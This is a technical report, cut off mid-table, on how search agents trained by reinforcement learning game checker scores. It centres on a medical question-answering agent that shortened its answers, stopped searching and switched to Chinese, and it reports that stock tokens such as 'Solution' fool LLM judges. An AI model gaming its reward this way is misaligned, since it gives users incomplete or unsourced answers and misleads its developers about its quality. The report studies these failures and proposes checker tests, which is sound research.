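# Short answers and skipped searches: how language-model agents game checker scores, and how to prevent it

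## How an agent is trained against a checker, and what the two shortcuts are

A search agent is a language model that can call a search engine while it works on a question. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. This report calls the scorer a *checker*, though papers also use other names, such as verifier and judge. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and one complete attempt at a question, including its searches, reasoning and answer, is called a *rollout*.

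The checker replaces a person who would judge whether an answer is correct, supported by the evidence, and useful. No checker measures all of that, so some agents say very little, withhold an answer, or stop searching, which raises their scores without improving their answers. These faults are easy to miss because a short answer or a skipped search is sometimes right.

### One question, from query to score

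In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) described a design that several later agents extend. They gave Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters a search tool over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. In a short prompt, they instructed the model to reason first, search any number of times if it lacked some knowledge, and then give the answer "without detailed illustrations".

One of Jin and colleagues' example questions asks for the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The trained policy writes a query about the perfume between two markers. The surrounding software detects the markers, runs the search and appends the top passages (three by default) to the rollout. One passage names the singer, Britney Spears. The policy searches for her birthplace, and a new passage gives McComb, Mississippi. It then runs a third search, on McComb itself, which adds nothing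 the answer needs. The policy writes "McComb, Mississippi" between answer markers, and the rollout ends. The three searches and the answer use all four actions allowed per rollout.

The checker extracts the text between the answer markers and compares it with the reference answer. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. This is an *outcome reward* because it depends only on the final answer, so searches matter only if they influence that answer. A *process reward* would also score intermediate steps or evidence.

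An outcome reward can still teach a model to search. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter base model reached an average exact-match score of 0.431 after this training, compared with 0.276 for the same model after reinforcement learning without a search tool. On the perfume question, the model without search named Beyoncé and answered "Houston". But the reward doesn't depend on how the model reaches its answer, so a rollout that produced "McComb, Mississippi" from memory or by a lucky guess would have earned the same 1 as the rollout that found the evidence.

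### What a checker can measure

The 0-or-1 comparison is *exact match*. Its usual form comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, which ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" and then requires the answer to equal one of the reference answers. SQuAD also introduced a softer score, word-overlap *F1*. It treats the answer and the reference as bags of words and combines precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer):

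$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Applied to the perfume question, the two scores come out as follows.

| Answer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| McComb, Mississippi | 1 | 1 |
| McComb | 0 | 0.67 |
| Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi | 0 | 0.44 |
| Houston | 0 | 0 |

The full sentence is correct and complete, yet it scores below the answer that leaves out the state, because five of its seven words are not in the reference. Exact match can also reject a correct answer because of its wording. Jin and colleagues list as a failure a question about the debut album of the band Weezer. The policy's answer, "Weezer", was counted as wrong because the reference is "The Blue Album", even though the passage it had found calls the album self-titled. Human answers lose points for wording too. When the SQuAD team scored one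 human answer against the others, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%, and most mismatches came from phrases that one person included and another left out.

Which of the two scores a run used matters, and the literature does not always report it reliably. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, describe Search-R1 as trained on F1, but Jin and colleagues state that they computed the reward by exact match.

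Word matching works poorly for longer answers because no reference text can cover every acceptable explanation. *FActScore* (2023), an evaluation method for long texts, instead checks an answer claim by claim. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, describes the two steps. A model first splits the answer into claims, which are short statements that each hold one piece of information, and then compares each claim with a knowledge source. The score is the *support rate*, the fraction of claims that the source supports.

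The comparison step is often a task called natural language inference (NLI). It takes a premise, here the retrieved passage, and a hypothesis, here the claim, and assigns one of three labels. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) defines them by truth values:

- *Entailment*, or supported: if the premise is true, the claim must be true.
- *Contradiction*: if the premise is true, the claim must be false.
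- *Neutral*: if the premise is true, the claim could be either.

The passage about Curious gives its release as September 2004. It supports the claim that the perfume came out in 2004 and contradicts the claim that it came out in 2006. The claim that Curious outsold every other Spears perfume is neutral, because the passage ranks it among department-store fragrances of 2004 and doesn't compare it with her others. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses neutral for all remaining cases, so a true and useful claim is neutral whenever the search missed the passage that would support it.

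Claim-level scores also give every claim equal weight, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* states explicitly. The sentence that answers the user's question therefore counts no more than a remark about the perfume bottle.

### How the score changes the policy

A reward of 0.5 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so training compares each reward with a baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Jin and colleagues used by default, trains a second model to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, instead samples several rollouts of the same question and uses their average reward. Jin and colleagues also trained their agent with GRPO, using five rollouts per question. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar search agent trained with GRPO without worked examples of reasoning.

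For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of rollout $i$ is its distance from the group's mean, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Under an outcome reward, every word the policy wrote in a rollout receives the same advantage. A positive advantage makes those words more likely next time, and a negative one makes them less likely. Search-R1 leaves the retrieved passages out of the update because the policy did not write them. To limit the change, the method clips large updates and penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model.

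If four rollouts earn rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 0.6, so the deviations are +0.3 for the best rollout and −0.1 for each of the others. The squared deviations average 0.03, so the standard deviation is 0.173. Dividing each deviation by 0.173 gives an advantage of +1.73 for the best rollout and −0.58 for each of the others.

If the rewards are instead 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, the gap between the best rollout and the rest shrinks from 0.4 to 0.01. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same.

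| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.173 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5025 | 0.0043 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Some implementations divide the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, which changes the advantages to +1.5 and −0.5. Many add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero (*OR Else*, 2026). A constant far below 0.004 leaves the second row of the table unchanged.

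According to *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for language-model reasoning, the rescaling keeps the training signal reliable when rewards are sparse. But it also means GRPO cannot distinguish a much better answer from one that scores only 0.01 higher. If that difference is random noise, it favours different kinds of answer on different questions, and most of the effect cancels. If, however, slightly shorter answers score 0.01 higher on question after question, the effect does not cancel, because each of those groups pushes towards shorter answers at full strength.

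Training reinforces rare successes even more strongly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that advantages are larger when nearly all rollouts for a question get the same reward. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question. With rewards of 0 or 1, a lone success among 64 gets an advantage of about +7.9, while each success in a group with 32 successes gets +1. Developers want this when the lone success is a hard proof, but the advantage is just as large when it is the first rollout to stumble on a weakness in the checker.

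The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. When all rollouts of a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the question provides no training signal from the checker. This happens when exact match marks every answer wrong, or when a claim checker gives every claim the same label.

### Reward hacking and the two shortcuts

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, describes *reward hacking* as an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but is not the intended behaviour. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define it formally in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Let $r^\star(x,y)$ measure how well output $y$ meets what the developers want for input $x$, and let $\tilde r(x,y)$ be the reward that training uses in its place. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation makes outputs with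 a high $\tilde r$ more likely while $r^\star$ gets worse.

A model can learn these shortcuts without planning to. Rogero collects cases from 2026 in which models reasoned explicitly about fooling a grader, but also older ones in which simple systems found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident. A search agent can do the same, because some of its rollouts happen to be shorter than others and some skip the search. If those rollouts score a little higher, GRPO makes the model more likely to produce similar ones.

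The *brevity shortcut* raises the checker's score by leaving out information the user needed. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together. A full answer names the risk, the dose at which it matters, the warning signs and what to do about them. A checker that compares these claims with three retrieved passages may find support for most of them and label the rest neutral. An answer that says only "they can interact" makes one claim, and the passages support it. Because the support rate is an average over claims, dropping the neutral ones raises it. *FActScore* notes that it measures precision and not recall, so a model that writes fewer facts may score higher.

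The extreme case of saying less is *answer avoidance*, in which the agent gives no final answer because a wrong one would score the same. Under exact match, a blank and a wrong answer both earn 0. *FActScore* averages only over the questions a model answers, so a model can raise its score by declining the hard ones.

*Search avoidance* means answering from memory when the question calls for retrieved evidence. An agent trained with an outcome reward can score well this way if its memory is right often enough, because the score does not depend on where the answer came from. This can harm the user, since the answer may be out of date and nobody can trace it to a source. Fixing one shortcut can also expose the other. After Ji and colleagues penalised very short answers, their medical agent began to skip searches.

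### When a short answer or a skipped search is fine

A drop in response length during training is not by itself evidence of a fault, because a short answer can be complete. The Search-R1 instructions ask for answers as brief as "McComb, Mississippi". When Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model, its responses shortened sharply over the first 100 steps while the reward rose slightly. They attribute the drop to the loss of filler words. Length and reward then rose together as the model searched more often. The length figure includes the retrieved passages, so the later rise does not mean that the answers themselves grew.

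Skipping a search can be equally sensible. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish *over-search*, where a model retrieves what it already knows, from *under-search*, where it doesn't look up what it doesn't know. They took two trained agents' rollouts on four benchmarks whose questions need several facts, and split them into steps. To measure over-search, they asked each model to answer its own search queries without the search tool. Search-R1 could have answered correctly without searching in 27.7% of its search steps, and a similar agent, R1-Searcher, in 20.2%. The third query in the perfume example looks like over-search, though Jin and colleagues read it as the model verifying its own conclusion.

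Wu and colleagues measured under-search as the share of steps without a search whose content was wrong, which was 33.98% for Search-R1 and 63% for R1-Searcher. These rates are best read as upper estimates, because a step can also go wrong when the model reasons badly from a passage it has already found, which another search would not fix. Still, the same agent searched when it didn't need to and did not search in some steps where it was wrong, so neither a high nor a low number of searches is good in itself.

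An agent that gives a short answer or skips a search may be working efficiently or taking a shortcut, depending on the effect on the user. It is taking a shortcut if its score rises while an independent measure of the user's goal does not. The case is clear if the independent measure falls. If it stays flat, users may not have been harmed yet, but they haven't benefited from the higher score, so further training on that score is no longer justified.

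An independent measure has to be able to detect the reward's mistakes. Jin and colleagues evaluated their agent by exact match on seven benchmarks, five of which had supplied none of its training questions. Results on those five show whether the skill carries over to new kinds of question. They cannot show whether exact match captures what a user wants, because the reward used the same rule and both would reject the Weezer answer. A better measure comes from human readers, from reference answers written by experts, or from a *reference panel* of stronger or separate judges that played no part in training. The measure also has to fit the question. A user asking about the perfume needs only the correct place name, but one asking about the two medicines also needs the dose and the warning signs.

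### Why the familiar length problem runs the other way

Chatbot training commonly uses a learned preference reward, a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Wang and colleagues list verbosity, the opposite of giving short answers, among the typical results of hacking this reward. They argue that training a reward model compresses many human criteria into one number that still reflects surface traits such as length and formatting, and that the policy amplifies those traits because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

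GRPO itself can also favour longer responses. *OR Else* cites a corrected variant, Dr. GRPO, whose developers found this bias in the original method. The bias seems to come from the formula in *DeepSeekMath*, which averages over the words of each rollout, so each word in a long, poor rollout carries a smaller share of the penalty.

A claim checker that scores the support rate discourages additional claims, whereas a preference reward may encourage them because they can make an answer look more thorough. Each new claim could be labeled neutral or contradicted, and a claim that the passages support adds nothing once the rate is 100%. Penalizing long answers, a natural remedy for a verbose chatbot, would then give the agent another reason to write less.

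## A medical question-answering agent that took both shortcuts

In May 2026, Ji and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh described a medical question-answering agent that took both shortcuts in a single series of experiments. To find out which kind of checker makes a good reward, they changed only the checker and kept the agent, the search index and the training method fixed. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the agent's answers shrank to a third of their length. In later experiments, it stopped searching and then began to answer English questions in Chinese.

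The same group's *MedRAGChecker* (2026) also checks medical answers claim by claim, but only to evaluate finished answers. No policy learns from its scores, so a weakness in the checker can distort them without changing how an agent behaves.

### The agent and its four checkers

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Ji and colleagues trained with GRPO on 1,513 medical questions from three public collections, MedRedQA, LiveQA-Med and PubMedQA.

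The policy had two tools, search and check. A search returned five passages from an index of about 26 million passages, mostly from PubMed abstracts, and the software added at most 768 tokens (words or parts of words) of this text to the rollout. A check sent a draft answer to the checker and showed the policy the verdict. If the policy still had a check left when it gave its final answer, the software ran one automatically.

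Ji and colleagues compared four checkers:

- The *log-probability scorer* uses Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, and reads the label from the probabilities that the model gives to the possible labels.
- The *MedNLI classifier* is PubMedBERT, a small model pretrained on biomedical papers, with an added output layer for the three NLI labels. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned it on 11,232 sentence pairs from clinical notes, and it chose the right label for 84.1% of the test pairs.
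- The *hybrid* uses GPT-4o-mini to split the answer into claims and an NLI model to label them.
- The *GPT-4o-mini checker* leaves both steps to GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model.

### The reward formula

For each rollout, Ji and colleagues computed the reward

$$R = r_{\text{base}}\,(1 + \alpha\,\varphi) + P_{\text{fmt}}$$

- $r_{\text{base}}$ is the base reward, which compares the answer with a reference answer and also scores its format.
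- $\varphi$ is the checker's verdict on the whole answer, between −1 and +1. Supported claims raise it, contradicted claims lower it, and an answer with only neutral claims gets 0.
- $\alpha$ sets the weight of the verdict. It was 1 in the main runs.
- $P_{\text{fmt}}$ is the format penalty: −0.5 if the answer markers are missing, −0.3 if the answer has fewer than 50 characters, and 0 otherwise.

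The base reward is a weighted average of exact match, word-overlap F1 and a format score:

$$r_{\text{base}} = 0.583\,\text{EM} + 0.25\,F_1 + 0.167\,\text{Fmt}$$

The format score is 0 for a missing answer and 0.5 for one under 20 characters. It then rises linearly from 0.5 at 20 characters to 1 at 80, and stays at 1 for longer answers.

Exact match has the largest weight but hardly affects the reward, because the reference answers run to more than 500 characters and a free-text answer will almost never reproduce one word for word. The trained agents reached an F1 of about 0.2, which contributes 0.05. Any text of at least 80 characters between the answer markers adds another 0.167 through the format score. The format score therefore made up about three quarters of a typical base reward.

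This weakens a safeguard in the formula. Ji and colleagues multiplied the verdict by the base reward, instead of adding it, so that a well-supported wrong answer would earn almost nothing, because the product is close to 0 whenever $r_{\text{base}}$ is. But $r_{\text{base}}$ can't fall below 0.167 for an answer of 80 characters. The table applies the formula with $\alpha = 1$ to four answers with invented F1 scores and verdicts.

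| Answer | F1 | φ | Base reward | Format penalty | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, half of its claims supported, the rest neutral | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 85 characters, fully supported | 0.10 | 1 | 0.192 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 85 characters, fully supported, beside the point | 0 | 1 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 40 characters, fully supported | 0.06 | 1 | 0.126 | −0.3 | −0.05 |

The short answer scores higher than the full one, and a supported sentence that doesn't address the question ties with it. The penalty lowers only the 40-character answer's score.

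Ji and colleagues' example of a very short answer, to a question about psoriasis, is 85 characters long. That is enough for a sentence such as "Psoriasis is a chronic skin condition that can be treated with topical medications", but not enough to also say which medicine to use, how long to use it or when to see a doctor. An 85-character answer already gets the maximum format score and a penalty of 0, so only the small F1 term reflects the missing details.

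### From short answers to answers in Chinese

Ji and colleagues started with the GPT-4o-mini checker and no safeguards, then added a countermeasure for each fault they found.

| Change to the training | What the policy then did |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini checker, no safeguards | Average answer length fell from 394 to 130 characters |
| Format penalty | Length recovered to 216 characters, but 98% of samples made no search |
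| Bonus of 0.1 for searching | 96.6% of samples included a search, but length fell to 141 characters |
| Limits on searches, checks and turns | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese |
| "Always respond in English" in the prompt | The Chinese answers disappeared |

Ji and colleagues explain the first step by noting that an answer with fewer claims gives the checker less to contradict. The format penalty then restored some of the lost length. This is surprising because the penalty applied only to outputs that were under 50 characters or had no answer markers, and the average was already 130 characters. The format score treats an answer without markers as having zero length. If the reported average does the same, part of the recovery may come from restored markers rather than longer answers.

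The 0.1 bonus was large compared with a typical base reward of about 0.22. It rewarded the agent for searching whether or not the answer used the result, a weakness that search bonuses in other systems share. Answers became shorter again once the agent searched. This fits the explanation for the first step, because the checker can find contradictions between the answer and the retrieved passages.

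Ji and colleagues next sorted the questions by difficulty, using surface features such as length, clinical keywords and words like "why" or "how". They allowed one search, one check and three turns for an easy question, and four searches, three checks and seven turns for a hard one. Under these limits, the policy began answering in Chinese, which Qwen2.5 had learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues suggest that Chinese answers earned a similar F1 and were less likely to be contradicted, because the checker worked in English. The F1 claim is doubtful because a Chinese answer shares few words with an English reference apart from numbers and perhaps drug names. The format score is a more likely cause. It counts characters in any language, so Chinese answers kept most of the base reward.

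The order of events is less certain than it appears in the table. In Ji and colleagues' step-by-step plots of training, the checker's reward levelled off at about step 50, answers shortened at about step 60, searches declined at about step 110, and text in other languages appeared at about step 140. They label these curves as the GPT-4o-mini run without safeguards. If the label is correct, all three faults developed in one run, and their claim that each countermeasure exposed the next fault loses much of its support. The faults may simply have taken different amounts of time to appear. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore record length, searches and language from the first step.

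### The verdict when the agent had not searched

Whether the policy benefits from skipping a search depends on the value of $\varphi$ when there is no evidence. The published algorithm sets $\varphi$ to 0 at the start of a rollout. When the policy answers, the software runs the checker on the answer and the retrieved passages. The algorithm has no separate rule for a rollout that retrieved nothing.

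If the checker labels every claim neutral in that case, $\varphi$ is 0 and the agent receives only the base reward. An agent that searches and has most of its claims supported receives almost twice as much, so training should have encouraged searching, but the policy stopped searching. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini labelled claims as supported because they matched its own knowledge, with no passage to support them. Another is that the retrieved passages contradicted so many claims that searching lowered the reward, but this is hard to reconcile with the 86.1% support rate that Ji and colleagues report for this checker.

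Their evaluation has a similar gap, because an agent can have a high support rate while searching for fewer than a third of its questions. On MEDIQA, a set of 85 questions, the agent trained with the MedNLI classifier made no searches, and Ji and colleagues recorded its support rate as 0 by default. They did not apply this rule everywhere. With the limits on searches in place, the agent trained with GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.31 searches per question, so at most 31% of its answers can have had any evidence. If the rest had counted as 0, its support rate would be about 31% at best, assuming that answers contain similar numbers of claims, but the reported figure is 88.2%. Either the calculation left out answers without a search, or it credited claims that had no evidence.

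*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives its medical agent a negative faithfulness score and no credit for a correct answer if the agent retrieves nothing. With the paper's weights, a rollout without a search earns −0.25 even when the answer is right. A correct answer whose claims all pass the checker earns more than 1.

### Signal collapse

The log-probability scorer had the opposite problem. It labelled 97–99% of claims neutral regardless of the evidence. Ji and colleagues call this *signal collapse*: a checker gives nearly every claim the same label, so its verdict no longer separates good answers from bad ones. In the formula, $\varphi$ is then close to 0 for every rollout, and the reward reduces to

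$$R \approx r_{\text{base}} + P_{\text{fmt}}$$

Collapse reduces only the checker's share of the training gradient to zero, although Ji and colleagues write that it does so to the whole gradient. F1 and the format terms still differ between rollouts, so they still give GRPO a gradient.

The collapse is weak evidence about the answers themselves. The scorer labelled 0% of the agent's claims as supported, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 80.1% of claims from the same agent as supported. The agent's evidence largely supported its answers, but the scorer failed to detect this.

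To find the cause, Ji and colleagues repaired the log-probability scorer one step at a time.

| Setup | Support rate |
|---|---|
| Original scorer, evidence cut to 256 tokens | 0% |
| Evidence extended to 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini also splits the answer into claims | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini also labels the claims | 65.6–77.5% |

The 256-token limit had reduced the retrieved passages to one or two sentences, which could cut off the support for a claim. Better splitting of sentences that contain several statements changed little, although one unsupported detail can keep such a sentence from counting as supported. Replacing the scorer added another 28 to 40 percentage points. Ji and colleagues attribute this gain to a bias towards neutral in log-probability scoring.

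They conclude that collapse is specific to log-probability scoring, because the MedNLI classifier gave varied labels without any repairs. Their own results support a narrower conclusion, since longer evidence alone took the same scorer from 0% to 35.7%. The collapse required both a scorer biased towards neutral and evidence too short to overcome that bias. A team that sees only neutral labels should first read the text the checker receives.

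### Whether a moderate signal is best

Ji and colleagues evaluated the agents on 1,479 questions from four test sets. They measured answer quality mainly by *BERTScore*, which uses a language model to compare the words of an answer with those of a reference by their meaning in context. It penalizes rewording less than F1 does, but it doesn't measure factual accuracy, and the study had no human evaluation.

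| Checker used in training | Support rate | BERTScore | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability scorer | 0% (80.1% by GPT-4o-mini's labels) | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| MedNLI classifier | 54.0% | 0.600 | 0.215 |
| Hybrid | 75.8% | 0.565 | 0.186 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.1% | 0.591 | 0.184 |
| GPT-4o-mini with all countermeasures | 100% | 0.601 | 0.203 |

Without training, the model scored 0.538. Ji and colleagues call the MedNLI classifier a moderate signal and GPT-4o-mini a strong one, and conclude that a moderate signal trains the better agent. "Strong" here refers to the share of a trained agent's claims that the checker accepts. Other studies evaluate checkers differently. For instance, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures how often a checker credits answers that independent judges reject.

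Some results support their conclusion. The agent trained with the classifier had the higher BERTScore and F1 on all four test sets. On MIRAGE, a medical benchmark that Ji and colleagues had not used in training, it answered 58.3% of questions correctly, against 52.1% for the other agent. In a separate comparison, BERTScore rose from 0.558 without a checker to 0.591 with a general-purpose NLI classifier and 0.600 with the medical one.

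But the differences in BERTScore are tiny. The classifier leads GPT-4o-mini by 0.009 and the collapsed scorer by 0.001. The GPT-4o-mini agent with all countermeasures scores 0.601, level with the classifier. Ji and colleagues trained each configuration with a single random seed, and they acknowledge that the 0.009 gap could be noise. Agreement across four test sets doesn't rule this out, because all four scores come from the same training run.

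Their data allow a rough estimate of how much such runs vary. In one run they kept the checks but set $\alpha$ to 0, so the verdict did not affect the reward. This makes the reward almost the same as with a collapsed checker. That run scored 0.576, while the run with the collapsed checker scored 0.605 under the same limits on searches and turns. The gap of 0.029 is three times the difference the conclusion depends on, though some of it may be because the policies received different feedback from their checkers.

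The runs with other values of $\alpha$ point the same way.

| α | BERTScore, MedNLI classifier | BERTScore, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.547 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.584 |

Ji and colleagues had predicted that the classifier would keep performing well at every weight and that GPT-4o-mini would do worse as the weight increased. With the classifier, the score fell by 0.069 when they halved the weight, which put it slightly below the untrained model's, and by 0.055 when they doubled it. GPT-4o-mini scored higher at a weight of 2 than at 0.5, and beat the classifier at both. On F1, the classifier leads at 0.5 and 1 but not at 2.

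They also trained two other policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Policy | Log-probability scorer | MedNLI classifier | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.591 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.594 | 0.591 | 0.582 or 0.565 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.597 | 0.521 | 0.437 |

The log-probability scorer matches the classifier on both Qwen models and is far ahead on Llama, where Ji and colleagues also observed the collapse. A checker with almost no signal should not do this well if a moderate signal is what improves the answers. Ji and colleagues suggest that the routine of searching, checking and answering teaches the policy to produce a complete answer between the right markers. An agent trained with search alone did this in 58.6% of its outputs and scored 0.537, while the agent trained with the collapsed checker did it in 98.9%. Much of the gain over the untrained model may therefore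 come from format rather than from the checker's signal.

The support rates cannot settle the question either, because it is unclear which checker produced the 54.0%. Ji and colleagues list the use of GPT-4o-mini to calculate the support rate as a limitation, but elsewhere they present 54.0% as the classifier's own verdicts. If each checker judged its own agent, the rates depend on the checkers as much as on the answers. If GPT-4o-mini judged both, the classifier's agent wrote less well-supported answers than the agent whose checker had collapsed.

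Some of the figures also conflict. The two values for Qwen3-4B with GPT-4o-mini come from different tables in the same study. The GPT-4o-mini agent with all countermeasures has a support rate of 100% in the text and 88.2% in a table. In the comparison with and without search limits, the classifier's row without limits has exactly the same BERTScore, format rate and support rate as the log-probability scorer, which looks like a copying error. These conflicts don't affect the large changes in length and searching, but they are another reason not to rank checkers by differences in the third decimal place.

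### Whether the sequence is structural

Ji and colleagues call the sequence of faults "structural, not a tuning artifact". They argue that clipping and the penalty for moving away from the reference model limit the size of each update but not its direction. This is true of clipping, but the penalty also affects the direction, since it pulls the policy back towards a model that wrote longer answers, in English. Ji and colleagues used one small weight for the penalty, 0.001, and report no runs with a larger one. Their other evidence is that GPT-4o-mini still gave a support rate of 74.3% when they halved $\alpha$. For that run they list quality and support, but not answer length or the number of searches, which would show whether the shortcuts persisted.

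The other two policies did not repeat the sequence. With the MedNLI classifier, Qwen3-4B reached a support rate of 85.3%, about as high as Qwen2.5-7B's with GPT-4o-mini, yet it kept the required format and its F1 did not fall. Ji and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a smaller model has fewer shortcuts available to it. With GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B failed in a different way. Only half of its outputs contained a valid answer, but it did not switch to Chinese.

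Search avoidance also doesn't require a strong checker. The agent trained with the classifier made no searches on MEDIQA, yet it had the highest BERTScore of the four agents on that dataset. Ji and colleagues also tested their medically trained agents on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that each require several facts, and 98% of the samples contained no search. F1 was only 0.071, so these agents failed to search when they needed to.

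Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and an NLI checker, but with different results. Their reward gives an even stronger reason to write little, because the agent loses credit for a correct answer if even one claim falls below a threshold. Even so, their agent averaged 2.8 searches per question. Physicians had listed the claims that a good summary of the evidence should contain, and the F1 between the agent's claims and those lists rose from 65.1 before reinforcement learning to 82.6 after it. Merely dropping claims would have lowered recall. The sentences from Chen's agent were also no vaguer than those from an agent trained only on correct answers, with 2.3 specific medical terms each compared with 2.1. The main results are averages over three seeds.

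The two studies differ in more than the rule for empty searches. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 38,000 example rollouts that had each retrieved something and passed a check for support. Their questions also had fixed answers, such as a letter or "yes", so correctness carried far more weight than it did in the Pittsburgh reward. They did not test removing only the rule for empty searches, so we don't know how much it contributed to the effect. Their result does show that this policy, trained with this method and an NLI reward, can keep searching and giving informative answers.

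The task in *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) left little room for either shortcut. *EvidenceRL* also used GRPO with an NLI reward, but the model received the patient's record and any retrieved documents in its input, so it had no search to skip. It also had to give five ranked diagnoses with its reasoning, so it couldn't answer with a single safe statement. On cardiac cases, Llama-3.2-3B's F1 for its top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5, and its grounding score, which measures support in the record and documents, rose from 47.6 to 78.2.

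## Testing the checker before and during training

Ji and colleagues found the faults in their checkers by training agents against them. A few hundred calls to each checker would probably have revealed two of those faults sooner, since the log-probability scorer labelled almost every claim neutral and GPT-4o-mini gave full marks to an 85-character answer. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of reward programs for mathematics, tool calls and code, argues more generally that developers can measure a checker's reliability before training. Doing so can save a lot of computing time, since each training run in the mathematics experiments described below used 32 H100 processors for about three days.

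A practical order of work is:

1. Run the untrained policy on a sample of the training questions.
2. Count how the checker labels the claims in those rollouts.
3. Give the checker degenerate answers: an empty text, a single symbol, one safe sentence, and an answer written from memory.
4. Compare the checker with a reference panel, once before training and then at regular checkpoints.

These steps come from different studies, none of which ran all four on a search agent.

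### Counting labels on the untrained policy's rollouts

Developers usually choose a checker by its accuracy on a labelled test set. Ji and colleagues argue that the labels it gives to the policy's own rollouts matter more, because a checker can do well on balanced test pairs and still give nearly every claim in training the same label. Developers should count these labels under the conditions of the real run, with the same search tool, prompt and limit on how much evidence the checker receives. They should also sample several rollouts per question, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between rollouts for the same question.

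It is worth recording how often the checker assigns each label and how often every rollout for a question gets the same score. Suppose that 97% of labels are neutral, each answer makes five claims, and training compares eight rollouts per question. If the labels are independent, about 30% of the groups will have neutral labels on all 40 claims, so the checker's scores provide no training signal for those groups. In most of the other groups, one or two non-neutral labels determine which rollout ranks highest. Someone should read those labels before training depends on them.

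A large share of supported labels is harder to interpret, because it can come from good answers or a lenient checker. Ji and colleagues' prompt for GPT-4o-mini penalised neutral verdicts, which may have raised its support rate. The support rate also depends on the policy. The same MedNLI classifier accepted a far larger share of claims from Qwen3-4B than from Qwen2.5-7B. Developers therefore need to count the labels again whenever they change the policy, the prompt or the evidence limit.

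### Giving the checker degenerate answers

The next test uses answers that deserve little or no reward.

| Test answer | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Empty text | No reward |
| One symbol, or a stock opening such as "Solution" | No reward |
| One safe sentence taken from a full answer | A lower score than the full answer |
| A correct answer with no retrieved passages | Every claim neutral |
| The same answer with passages from an unrelated question | Every claim neutral or contradicted |

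The empty text tests the surrounding code as well as the model. Ji and colleagues compute their verdict as an average over claims, which is undefined when there are no claims, so the program must supply a value. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* gives examples of faults in this kind of code, including a checker that accepts the first number in a response. For a search agent, a rollout with two sets of answer markers is a similar test.

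Testing the checker on answers without relevant passages shows whether it relies on its own memory. If the checker still labels the claims in those answers as supported, the agent can earn the evidence reward without searching.

Checkers can accept responses that contain only a symbol or a stock opening. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:". The checker, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted them even though it had the reference answer. Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such responses on several checkers. The table shows how often each checker accepted them as correct on a set of questions from many subjects.

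| Response | LLaMA3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank space | 76.8% | 49.7% | 9.8% | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| : | 77.2% | 49.2% | 15.7% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Thought process: | 73.0% | 67.0% | 11.7% | 28.9% | 0.5% |
| Solution | 69.6% | 69.2% | 12.0% | 22.2% | 0.9% |

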